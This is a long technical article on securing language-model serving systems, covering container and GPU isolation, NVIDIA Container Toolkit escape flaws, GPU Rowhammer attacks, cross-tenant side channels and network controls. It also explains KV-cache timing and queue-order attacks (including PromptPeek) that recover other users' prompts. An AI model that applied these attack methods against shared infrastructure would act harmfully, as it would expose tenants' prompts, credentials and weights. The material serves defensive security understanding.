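# Workload isolation, least privilege, patching and credential rotation for LLM infrastructure

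## What a model-serving system holds and what the baseline controls are

A large language model (LLM) is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. A model-serving system is the machines and software that run such a model for other people, receiving prompts over a network and sending back replies. Organisations usually add these systems to their existing IT infrastructure, often on rented cloud machines, so operators begin with four defences that cloud engineers used long before language models. They isolate workloads from one another, grant as few permissions as they can, patch software promptly, and either replace credentials regularly or make them short-lived. How well these defences protect the system depends on what it holds, which is easiest to see by following one request through it.

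### From prompt to reply

Suppose someone in a law office pastes a contract into an application that writes summaries. The application sends the text to the serving system's public address, along with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. A gateway decrypts the connection, checks the key, counts the request against the customer's quota and may pass the text through a content filter.

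Behind the gateway, a router sends each request to one of several identical copies of the model server, the program that loads a model onto accelerators and answers requests. Examples are vLLM, SGLang and Triton. The accelerators are mostly GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. A router for language models can spread requests evenly, as an ordinary load balancer would, but it can also use each server's queue length and whether a server has recently processed the same opening text to choose between them.

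The model server splits the contract into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and batches the request with other customers' requests to keep the GPU busy. The GPU processes the whole prompt first, then produces the reply one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, and recomputing everything at each step would be too slow, so the server keeps the intermediate results in GPU memory. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "key" and "value" vectors in it. If a model has 32 layers and keeps 8 pairs of vectors per layer for each token, with 128 numbers in each vector, the cache holds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token. That is 128 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a contract of 8,000 tokens takes up about a gigabyte. While the cache exists, data computed from the contract shares GPU memory with data computed from other customers' prompts.

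Finally, the server turns the tokens into text and streams the reply through the gateway, which counts tokens for billing. A copy of the contract may remain in the logs. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide for customers running models on Google's managed clusters, advises against logging prompts or replies unless the organisation's policy explicitly permits it.

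### Where the weights are, and who gives the orders

The weights are usually kept as ordinary files in cloud storage. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the files total 140 gigabytes. When a new copy of the model server starts, it presents a credential to the storage service, fetches the files and loads them into the memory of one or more GPUs. Every running copy therefore holds the weights in usable form and needs a credential that gives access to the storage. Google Cloud encrypts stored files by default, but this doesn't protect the copies in memory. It also offers machines that encrypt memory in use (confidential computing), but warns that they don't protect against an exploit in the application or an authorised user with access to the machine.

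Many systems use Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers across a cluster of machines, to decide which machine runs each server and with what permissions. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from its neighbours. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, and its control plane schedules them and sets their permissions. Users' prompts never pass through the control plane, which takes instructions from platform administrators and automated deployment tools. Anyone who can give it instructions can usually start a new workload with access to the weights or open a shell inside a running one, so an administrator's login is about as sensitive as the storage credential.

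The smallest installations have the same parts but lack most of the layers. A blog post for Kubernetes operators from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a typical one, with a model server in a pod, a network address in front of it, and a chat page that sends prompts to that address. Kubernetes reports healthy pods and clean logs, but it cannot determine whether a prompt should go through or whether a reply contains a password.

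### What attackers come for

Model weights are a target for intelligence services and for rivals who want to avoid the cost of training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware without paying for access or going through the gateway and filter. If the developer has published the weights, they are no longer secret, but an attacker who can overwrite the weight files can still change how the model behaves for every user.

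Prompts and replies interest different people. The contract from the law office is worth little to a rival AI company but a lot to the other side in the deal. An extortionist, a nosy employee of the serving company, or another tenant (a customer on the same infrastructure) might also want it. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before each user's text, also belongs in this category. CNCF warns that credentials an operator leaves there can appear in replies.

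Attackers can also steal computing time. An attacker needs only a working API key or an unprotected endpoint to run prompts at the owner's expense or resell the access. Google Cloud lists "inference cost abuse" among the threats that operators should set alerts for, and suggests monitoring the number of tokens each session uses to detect it.

Credentials matter mostly because they give access to everything else. A serving system holds many of them, and most belong to programs. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists execution roles, API keys, service accounts, trust relationships between services and delegation tokens, and tells operators to catalogue them before an incident. An attacker who breaks into a model server may find a credential that gives access to the weight storage, even if the attacker has no interest in the server's current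 prompts.

### Four controls

A workload is a running program together with the container or virtual machine that holds it. Workload isolation means separating workloads so that a compromised one cannot read or alter the others or the host. For example, a web-hosting company may give each customer's site its own virtual machine, which has its own operating system. An intruder who gets in through one site's faulty plug-in then has to break out of the virtual machine to reach another site. Containers provide weaker isolation because they share the host's operating system.

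Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. A program that makes thumbnails has to read one storage folder and write to another. It does not need to delete anything or list the company's other files.

Patching means installing corrected software soon after a flaw becomes known. In the cloud, a team typically rebuilds the container image (the packaged file that containers start from) with the fixed component and replaces the running containers. Google Cloud's image registry can scan stored images for known flaws, but the team still has to rebuild the affected images.

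Credential rotation means replacing a key, token or password with a new one and invalidating the old one. A credential that soon expires on its own is better still. For example, the platform can give a nightly backup program a workload identity, which the program uses to obtain a token valid for an hour. A thief then has no password to copy from a configuration file. In an emergency, the operator cannot wait for a credential to expire and has to revoke it, which invalidates it immediately.

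Patching closes some of the ways an intruder can get in. Isolation and least privilege limit how far the intruder can get from the first foothold, and short credential lifetimes limit how long stolen credentials stay useful.

### What official guidance asks

Governments took the position early that AI systems need ordinary security first. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies apply the security practices and requirements for IT environments to AI systems too. They also advise making the same person accountable for the security of the AI system and of the organisation in general.

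The guidance is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threats and the stakes are high. It expressly excludes organisations that only use AI systems run by others.

Much of the agencies' list would suit any important server. They want models to run inside hardened containers or virtual machines, meaning ones stripped down and locked against tampering. They also want phishing-resistant logins and firewalls with allow lists, which block every connection the operator has not listed. They recommend stricter protection for the weights than most companies give an ordinary database, because in their view the weights condense the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. Operators should encrypt the weights, keep the decryption keys in a dedicated hardware device, store the weights in a separate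 restricted zone, and require two-person control so that no administrator can access them alone.

The 2024 document gives surprisingly little guidance on the other two controls, patching and credential rotation. Its section on regular updating and patching has one instruction, which is about re-testing the model after a change of model version. Software patches are mentioned elsewhere, next to a reminder to follow hardware vendors' notices about GPUs and CPUs. Credential management appears in a section on user training, qualified by "if possible", and the agencies set no interval for rotation.

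Later government documents have kept the premise. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes one on AI supply chains, whose publishers still refer readers to the 2024 text. On 1 May 2026, the same agencies, except the FBI, published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) (CISA, 2026). It covers systems in which a language model acts through software tools. The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage their security within existing frameworks. They are much firmer about privilege than in 2024, saying that an agent's permissions directly determine the risk it brings and that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also explain that attackers can impersonate agents by stealing keys that are static, shared among several agents or poorly protected.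 In October 2026, NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least-privilege access, single-use infrastructure and strict network allow lists behind a monitored gateway.

The US government has not yet given operators a detailed list of controls for language models that they could audit against. NIST has two projects that might supply something like it, but both are late or unfinished. One will produce overlays, which are selections from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it instead released an annotated outline, a discussion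 draft that it meant to develop into two formal reports (NIST, 2026). On 2 December 2026 that outline was still the newest document on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (NIST changed the project's name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence".) The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The page lists four further use cases, including language-model assistants, but has no draft for any of them.

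The second project is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk, to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft, which was open for public comment until 30 January 2026. NIST planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

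The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Its 13 principles use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard defines responsibilities more exactly than the 2024 guidance. Developers shall provide security patches where possible and have contingency plans for when they can't, and system operators shall deliver the patches to users. The standard is vaguer on weights, calling only for "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential.

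Set beside each other, the documents differ most on credentials:

| Control | NSA and partners, 2024 | ETSI, 2025 | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload isolation | Hardened containers or virtual machines; separate zone for weights | Separate environments for development and model tuning | Sandboxes for agents that run code; separate machines and network rules for tenants |
| Least privilege | Role-based or attribute-based access; two-person control over weights | Only the permissions on other systems that the AI system's function requires | Only the permissions the workload needs, with a separate account for each agent |
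| Patching | Follow hardware vendors' notices and apply patches | Developers provide patches, operators deliver them | Continuous scanning of container images |
| Credentials | A credential management system, if possible | No specific provision | Short-lived credentials through workload identity; secrets kept outside the cluster |

An operator who followed only the first two columns could leave a permanent storage key on every model server without breaking any explicit rule about credentials. The concrete instruction appears in the cloud provider's manual.

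### Who has to apply them

Google Cloud divides a deployment into an infrastructure layer, a model layer and an application layer. Google owns the infrastructure and secures it to a baseline, but the customer's platform administrators must also set up encryption, authentication of users and workloads, isolation between tenants, rate limits and logging. At the model layer, the model's owner is responsible for its integrity and for protecting its weights. The application layer includes the prompts, the code around the model and what users see. Its developers and operators share responsibility with the platform administrators for handling data, sandboxing, and defending against prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

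Who the model owner is depends on the deployment. If the law office's software supplier calls a managed model such as Google's Gemini, the model provider looks after the model layer, so the supplier has no model server to patch or weights to guard. The supplier is still responsible for its API key, its application's permissions and any document store the application can read. If the supplier instead downloads an open model and runs it on GKE, it is responsible for every layer, including a model it did not train.

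CNCF and Google Cloud disagree about how much work a managed service takes over from the customer. In CNCF's post, the provider handles prompt filtering, content moderation and rate limiting, and the customer gives up control in exchange for convenience. Google Cloud tells customers that they are still responsible for defending their particular application against prompt injection, even when the managed model has built-in safety filters. Google has an obvious interest in leaving that responsibility with customers, but its position is more convincing on this point, because a provider that can filter out text resembling an attack still doesn't know which of the law office's staff may see which client's contract.

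ETSI's roles span these layers. A company that both builds and deploys a model has the duties of a developer and a system operator. Where an outside party is responsible for some of the risks, ETSI recommends that operators get assurance that this party can manage them. It also recommends that contracts with cloud providers support compliance with the infrastructure requirements. Both are "should" provisions, so an operator can claim to meet the standard's requirements even if its cloud contract covers neither point.

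A company that runs its own model and sells access to many customers has the longest list of duties. Google Cloud expects it to add logical and physical separation between tenants, with dedicated groups of machines, separate namespaces (named partitions of a cluster) and network policies. Google Cloud also expects it to set a rate limit for each tenant and encrypt each tenant's stored data with a different key.

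## Isolating serving workloads from each other and from the host

An intruder who runs code inside a model server can read what that server holds, including the weights and the prompts it is processing. The boundary around the server determines what else the intruder can reach. Some providers rent out GPUs by running containers that customers upload. These customers can run code inside the boundary without breaking in, so it has to contain any hostile customer.

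### From a process to a separate machine

The weakest boundary is between two processes, or running programs, on one operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory and checks permissions whenever a process opens a file. If both processes run under the same user account, an attacker who controls one can usually read the other's files without bypassing any protection. If the accounts differ, the attacker needs an overly permissive file setting or a kernel flaw. This separation requires almost nothing extra because every server operating system already provides it.

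A Linux container gives a group of processes a private file tree, process list and set of network addresses, and limits their processor time and memory. The processes still send their requests, known as system calls, directly to the host's kernel, which accepts several hundred kinds. An attacker can escape by exploiting a flaw in that kernel or in the software that sets up the container, and an escape usually exposes every other container on the machine. A large part of containers' appeal is that programs run in them at almost full speed.

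A sandboxed container adds a layer between the program and the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker has to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the host that those calls can trigger. Each intercepted call takes longer, so programs that constantly open files and connections slow down the most. A model server that spends its time waiting for the GPU should slow down less.

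A small virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the few virtual devices it provides. These give the attacker much less code to search than a full Linux kernel. The drawbacks are slower start-up, extra memory for the second kernel and often the need to dedicate a whole GPU, since the simplest arrangement assigns a physical card to one virtual machine. Kata Containers, an open-source project, starts each pod in such a virtual machine. Google Cloud recommends either Kata or its own gVisor-based product, GKE Sandbox, for agents that execute generated code.

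An intruder on a dedicated machine has no other customer's workload to attack there, and has to cross the network or get into the systems that manage the machines to reach one. Dedicated hardware can cost more because it sits idle when its one customer isn't using it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference, although it studies cost and code quality rather than security. It compares a commercial API with an open model on a company's own four-GPU unit, using the work of a single developer. In its cost model, the company's hardware was 40.1% cheaper than the API if other users shared the GPUs and 43.8% more expensive if the company reserved them, so reserving the GPUs cost about 2.4 times as much as sharing them. One developer can hardly keep four GPUs busy, so the gap should be smaller for a service with steady traffic.

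### Why GPUs weaken the boundary

To use an NVIDIA GPU, a program in a container needs direct access to the host's GPU driver and a compatible version of NVIDIA's libraries. The driver runs in the host's kernel with full privileges. It also assigns GPU memory to each process and prevents processes from accessing one another's memory, so a flaw in the driver can break both the container boundary and the isolation between processes on the GPU.

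Giving each tenant its own part of the GPU doesn't remove this dependence. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), a study of leaks between GPU tenants, notes that containers on one machine share a driver even when each has a separate hardware partition. NVIDIA's vGPU gives each user a virtual machine with its own driver, but it doesn't support ARM machines.

In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) used records from Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service and reported that GPU nodes, the machines in a cluster that have GPUs, run privileged "by architectural necessity". In their account, an attacker who takes over a container on such a node frequently controls the node too, without needing an escape technique. They don't say how many nodes this applies to, and "necessity" is too strong for the model server itself, which doesn't need administrator rights to answer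 prompts. An operator can run it without them and confine those rights to the few helper containers that manage the GPUs, which need them for tasks such as installing drivers.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Containers usually get access to GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the driver's libraries and devices available inside a container as it starts. The toolkit does part of this work on the host, with high privileges, before all of the container's restrictions are in force. It also has to handle files from the container image, which a stranger may have built.

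Wiz, a cloud security software company, came to study the toolkit through its work on AI hosting services, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Its researchers found that such providers tended to run customers' models and training jobs as containers on shared machines, where several customers' applications used the same GPU. They wondered whether one customer could get access to another's prompts or models through the GPU, but set that question aside when they saw how many ways the toolkit might allow a container escape.

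Wiz reported the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. The toolkit checked that certain file paths lay inside the container but used them slightly later, and an attacker could build an image that changed them in between. This gave the container access to the host's files, which Wiz's researchers then used to gain full control of the host.

Wiz reported that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. According to Wiz (2024), Amazon Web Services confirmed that the flaw affected its managed Kubernetes service and its container operating system, Bottlerocket, and released patched versions of both. The attack arrived inside a container image, so the host did not have to be reachable from the internet.

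NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 on 26 September 2024, but its security team later found that the fix was incomplete. The remaining vulnerability, CVE-2025-23359, still affected operators who had patched in September and not updated since. Wiz named 1.17.4 as the version that fixed both vulnerabilities.

The flaw also affected containers inside gVisor, although Wiz's method of taking over the host needed changes on some Linux distributions. The sandbox limits how the container's own programs can interact with the host, but the flaw was in the toolkit, which acts on the container's behalf from outside the sandbox. If each customer had a virtual machine with its own GPU, the driver and toolkit would have run inside it, and a customer who escaped the container would still have been inside their own virtual machine. Wiz advises using at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization,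 wherever tenants share infrastructure.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, arose in how the toolkit prepared containers. It started a helper program on the host with administrator rights, and this program inherited environment variables (named settings) from the container image. Whoever wrote the image could therefore influence a privileged program on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could turn the helper off.

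In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), CISA lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". CISA made this assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did later.

Containers that received their GPUs through the Container Device Interface, a newer method, were not affected by the 2024 flaw, but the 2025 flaw did affect that method in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. An operator who used this method and had installed the complete fix for the first flaw could therefore still have been open to the second.

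A successor vulnerability was published on 1 July 2026, according to *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) from the Spanish cyber security institute INCIBE. It is another race between checking and using, and its effects can include running code and gaining privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. Red Hat gives the vulnerability a preliminary score of 8.5 and rates the attack as complex, though it requires only low privileges. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so upgrading is the only real option.

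What an attacker can reach after escaping a container depends on what is on the host. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, the slides of a talk by Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho, describes using the 2024 flaw at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. On the node, they found Kubernetes credentials that could be used to list 727 nodes and access customers' secrets, source code and models. They told the vendors and worked with the providers' security teams on fixes, but the only specific change the slides name is toolkit version 1.16.2, which contained the incomplete first fix. The complete fix in 1.17.4 closed this escape route but did not limit what a node's credentials could do, which is a matter of least privilege.

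### Sharing one GPU

Many models are too small to keep a GPU busy, so operators put several on one card. The simplest method is time-slicing, in which processes take turns on the whole GPU. Each process has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical memory locations. These tables keep the processes' address spaces separate, but all the data sits in the same physical memory.

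NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on a GPU at the same time, each using a share of its compute units. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that MPS does not isolate memory or caches. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) describes how a fatal memory fault in one process can also crash the context they all share, and presents changes to NVIDIA's open driver code that keep the nine kinds of fault a process can trigger from affecting the others. Without such changes, MPS is a poor choice for customers who have no reason to trust one another.

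Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions a GPU in hardware. Each partition has its own compute units, memory and part of the L2 cache, the fast memory that all compute units otherwise share (*GPU-Virt-Bench*, 2025). Only certain data-centre and high-end workstation cards support MIG, and they offer a fixed set of partition sizes.

The fixed partition sizes can waste capacity. NVIDIA's A100 has seven compute engines and eight memory blocks of 5 gigabytes each, according to *A Multi-Objective Framework for Optimizing GPU-Enabled VM Placement in Cloud Data Centers* (2025). Suppose an operator wants to serve a separate model with 7 billion weights to each of two law firms. At two bytes per weight, each model takes 14 gigabytes, so the partitions of 5 and 10 gigabytes are too small. The next size has 20 gigabytes and three compute engines. Two of these use all the memory and leave one engine idle.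 Each firm has about 6 gigabytes left for the KV cache and the server software. At the 128 kilobytes per token worked out earlier, that is enough for about 45,000 tokens, minus whatever memory the software uses.

MIG is mainly useful for small models. A model with 70 billion weights doesn't fit on even a whole A100 of this type, so its operator spreads it over several complete GPUs and serves all customers from the same model server. A shared KV cache on that server can leak information between customers, and MIG partitions don't prevent this.

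| Sharing mode | Compute units | Memory | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole GPU, in turns | One physical pool, with separate page tables | Caches, physical memory, driver |
| MPS | A share each, at the same time | One physical pool | Caches, physical memory, execution context, driver |
| MIG | Fixed set for each partition | Fixed set for each partition | Last-level cache of address translations; the driver, if tenants run in containers |

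### Faults in GPU memory

Page tables protect tenants only as long as their contents stay correct. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells, and reading one row extremely often can drain charge from neighboring rows until some of their bits change. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a GPU, reporting eight changed bits on an RTX A6000 workstation card. The same tests changed no bits on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

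Eight wrong bits could spoil a model's accuracy but gave the attacker no access. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) directed the changes at the page tables on the same kind of card, which gave an unprivileged program access to the entire GPU memory. The program could then read other processes' cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. The researchers also took control of the host, even though the IOMMU, a hardware component that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, was switched on.

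GPUBreach required the card's error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the GPU repair any single wrong bit in a small group and detect two. It uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such cards.

In August 2026, turning on error correction stopped being a sufficient defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a more intense way of reading the memory rows and tested it on four workstation cards. On the A6000 it produced about 114,000 changed bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first GPUHammer experiments. With so many errors, two or three sometimes fall into the same group, so the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour on the A6000 even with error correction on. Each unrepairable error stops every process on the GPU until someone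 resets it. If each repair took a typical 18 minutes, the card would be out of use for about five and a half hours a day.

The researchers also took over the host when error correction was on. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. Of the errors they found in that setting, 26 that the card detected were usable, but only on hosts with the IOMMU off. One undetected error also worked with the IOMMU on. Error correction and the IOMMU together therefore block most but not all of this attack.

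The attacker has to run a specially written program on the GPU, which a customer who only sends prompts to an API can't do. The attack therefore threatens providers who accept customers' own code, and any operator whose model server an intruder has already taken over. *GPUThor* changed no bits on the cards it tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in the data-centre GPUs that serve most large models, or on newer cards with the same kind of memory as the A6000. This doesn't show that those cards are immune, since attacks on the A6000 went from changing eight bits to changing more than 100,000 per gigabyte in little over a year.

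OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions, summarised NVIDIA's updated guidance in August. NVIDIA recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, choosing data-centre products where the stakes are higher, and reviewing which tenants share a GPU. It also tells administrators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG adds that a new driver alone does not fully solve the problem, because the fault is in the hardware. Some customers who rent GPUs can't turn on error correction. The provider of three of the four GPUs tested in *GPUThor* did not offer the option.

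### What tenants can learn by timing

A tenant may be able to learn about a neighbour's activity without reading its memory. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers what another tenant is doing from changes in the speed of its own work. *PAGE404* describes one that works across MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, and the driver moves busy regions to the GPU's own memory. All partitions share one set of counters and one driver, so activity in one partition changes how long these moves take in another.

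Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to tell which of several language models a neighbour was running, with an accuracy of around 90% or more, and to estimate how many tokens it had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. A spy could thus learn that the law office had just submitted a contract of about 8,000 tokens, but not what it said. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA has a fair point that the spy learns little, but it sells MIG on hardware isolation, and customers who rely on MIG to hide their level of activity don't get that protection.

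Virtual machines don't prevent every such leak either. *NVBleed* (2025) reports timing differences on NVLink that were visible between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud. The attack demonstrated there targeted Blender, a 3D graphics program, rather than a language model.

An attacker who controls a program in each of two partitions can use the same shared counters to send data between them. One program causes delays in a pattern that the other reads, at roughly 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, copying a 14-gigabyte model would take about five months, but copying a 40-character API key would take less than a twentieth of a second. Firewalls can't stop this traffic because it doesn't cross the network.

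### Network isolation

Most attackers have no such channel and must use the network to reach other systems or carry data away. By default, Kubernetes lets any pod connect to any other. Google Cloud recommends a policy that denies traffic between pods, between namespaces and out to the internet, except for applications that need it. The model server in the law-office example must accept connections from the router and connect to the weight storage and perhaps a monitoring system. It does not need to contact another customer's server or an arbitrary website.

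Google Cloud also recommends private nodes, which by default exchange no traffic with the public internet. Users then reach the service only through a managed entry point that can limit request rates and filter attacks. The operator restricts outbound traffic (egress) to an allow list of destinations. This blocks an intruder from sending the weights to an address not on the list, and the failed attempt may appear in the logs.

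In a typical cluster, the software that enforces these rules runs on the node, so an intruder who escapes the container and has full rights on the host can often disable or bypass them. A firewall outside the node keeps working after an escape, but traffic between two pods on the same machine doesn't pass through it.

Allow lists also have a gap when the permitted address belongs to a large shared service. A rule that lets the model server reach its cloud storage may also let an intruder upload files to another customer's account at the same address. Google offers a service perimeter around the organisation's cloud resources to address this, and recommends it for regulated workloads. Google says the perimeter prevents attackers from taking data outside it, even with valid stolen credentials.

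A shared service inside the cluster can also give tenants a route to each other. A job queue, log collector or package mirror has to accept connections from many workloads, so the network rules must permit them. Those rules can filter by workload and address, but usually not by whose data the workload requests. Two tenants whose servers aren't allowed to connect to each other may therefore both be able to read and write in the same queue.

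Replicate ran models that customers had packaged as containers, and sent prompts to them through a shared queue in a central Redis database. When Ben-Sasson and Riancho escaped from their container, they found the database password on the node. According to their slides, it let them access and interfere with prompts and results for both public and private models. They didn't have to break into other customers' containers, because the queue connected all of them. An operator can prevent this by giving each tenant a separate queue, or by issuing each workload its own credential and having the database reject requests for other workloads' jobs.

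## Keeping users apart inside one model server

Containers and virtual machines separate one program from another, but a model server is a single program. If the law office and the other side in its deal both use the same server, only the server's own code keeps their prompts apart.

### Why users share a process

A GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory to produce each token. For a model with 70 billion weights, that can mean reading 140 gigabytes per token, and with only one user the GPU spends most of its time reading rather than calculating. If 16 requests run together, one pass over the weights produces a token for each of them in little more time than a single request would take. Model servers therefore group requests into batches. Most now use continuous batching, in which a waiting request joins the batch as soon as enough GPU memory is free.

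Much of that memory goes to the KV cache, and servers save some of it by sharing entries between prompts. The entries for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can compute the entries for those tokens once and use them for both. Sharing stops at the first difference, even if the rest of the text is the same.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how two widely used servers cache the openings of prompts. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and looks up each block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the prompt's tokens up to the end of that block. SGLang stores the openings in a tree. Both keep old entries until memory runs short, so a prompt's entries can remain after its user has received the reply.

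In the coding study by Peng and colleagues, the agent resent its whole session with every request, and 99.3% of the prompt tokens sent to the commercial API came from the cache. Without caching, the 28-day bill would have been about $77,000 instead of $8,800. Few operators would give up such savings entirely, so most need to decide which users should share a cache.

When users share a process, a programming error can also expose one user's data to another. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI temporarily took ChatGPT offline in 2023 because a caching bug had let some users see other people's chat titles and histories. The timing leak is harder to fix because it occurs when the cache works as designed.

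### What the response time reveals

A server starts replying sooner when the opening of a prompt is already in its cache. Someone who guesses at a prompt, sends it and times the first token of the reply can therefore find out whether another user recently sent the same text.

In an example with invented numbers, a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second and needs another 50 milliseconds for everything else before the first output token appears. The law office has just submitted its 8,000-token contract, which follows a published template and gives the purchase price after 800 tokens. The buyer's lawyer uses the same service and knows everything in the contract except the price, so he submits copies with different prices.

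| Illustrative request | Tokens from cache | Tokens computed | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract with a new opening | 0 | 8,000 | 850 ms |
| The template with a wrong price | 800 | 7,200 | 770 ms |
| The template with the right price | 7,984 | 16 | about 52 ms |

If the lawyer guesses the right price, the server can reuse its cached work for almost the whole contract, instead of recomputing all the text after the price. If the price is one of 200 round figures, he needs at most 200 requests. He gets only one clean measurement per figure, because the server caches each guess too. The attack is harder if he also doesn't know a second term 500 tokens later, because a correct price then saves only 50 milliseconds, which is easier to miss on a busy server.

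*Mirage* (2026) describes the general method. The attacker sends a known opening, a guess at the next word or phrase and, if needed, some closing text, then repeats this with other guesses. Each correct guess becomes part of the known opening for the next round.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, timed 50 cached and 50 uncached requests on each of four fairly small models. The average time to the first token was between 20 and 318 milliseconds for cached requests, depending on the model, and between 786 and 2,998 milliseconds for uncached ones. The two groups were completely separable, even over an internet connection with a round trip of 78 milliseconds. In simulations, random network delays with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds didn't hide the difference, but delays of 500 milliseconds began to blur it. The experiment shows that an outsider can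 recognise when a prompt's opening is cached, which is easier than recovering unknown text. A data-centre GPU would process the same prompts faster, leaving a smaller gap.

Some services report cache use directly, so an attacker wouldn't need to measure timing. The commercial API in the coding study lists cached tokens separately in its usage records. If customers shared a cache, an attacker could use that count alone to check whether a guess was right.

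### Recovering a whole prompt

PromptPeek, an attack by Wu and colleagues, uses the order of replies instead of their speed. SGLang's scheduler can process waiting requests with the longest cached openings first. Suppose a victim's prompt begins "Summarise this lease" and the attacker has already recovered "Summarise this". The attacker runs a language model on their own computer to generate likely next words, such as "lease", "letter" and "report". They also pick a very unlikely continuation, such as a percent sign, for dummy requests.

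The attacker sends enough dummies to fill the running batch and start a queue, then the three candidates, then more dummies. The running dummies put "Summarise this %" in the cache, so the queued dummies match three tokens (counting each word or sign as one). "Summarise this lease" also matches three, because the victim's prompt put those words in the cache. The other two candidates match only two and go to the back of the queue. If the reply to "lease" arrives between the replies to the two groups of dummies, the guess was right. The attacker then moves on to the next token.

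Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, running on one A100 GPU with simulated users. When the attacker knew a prompt's template but not the user's input, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the input 99% of the time on average. It recovered the template 98% of the time when the attacker knew the input, and succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew neither. In one case, the attacker knew the template and needed only 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height, so rate limits would have to be very strict to stop such an attack.

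The test conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. The first figure includes partial recovery, and the attacker's guesses came from the same model the victim used. The general prompts came from conversations between two chatbots, which a language model may predict more easily than a lawyer's notes. Some tokens took thousands of guesses, and the victim's prompt has to stay in the cache during the attack. The attacker has less time on a busy server with little spare memory.

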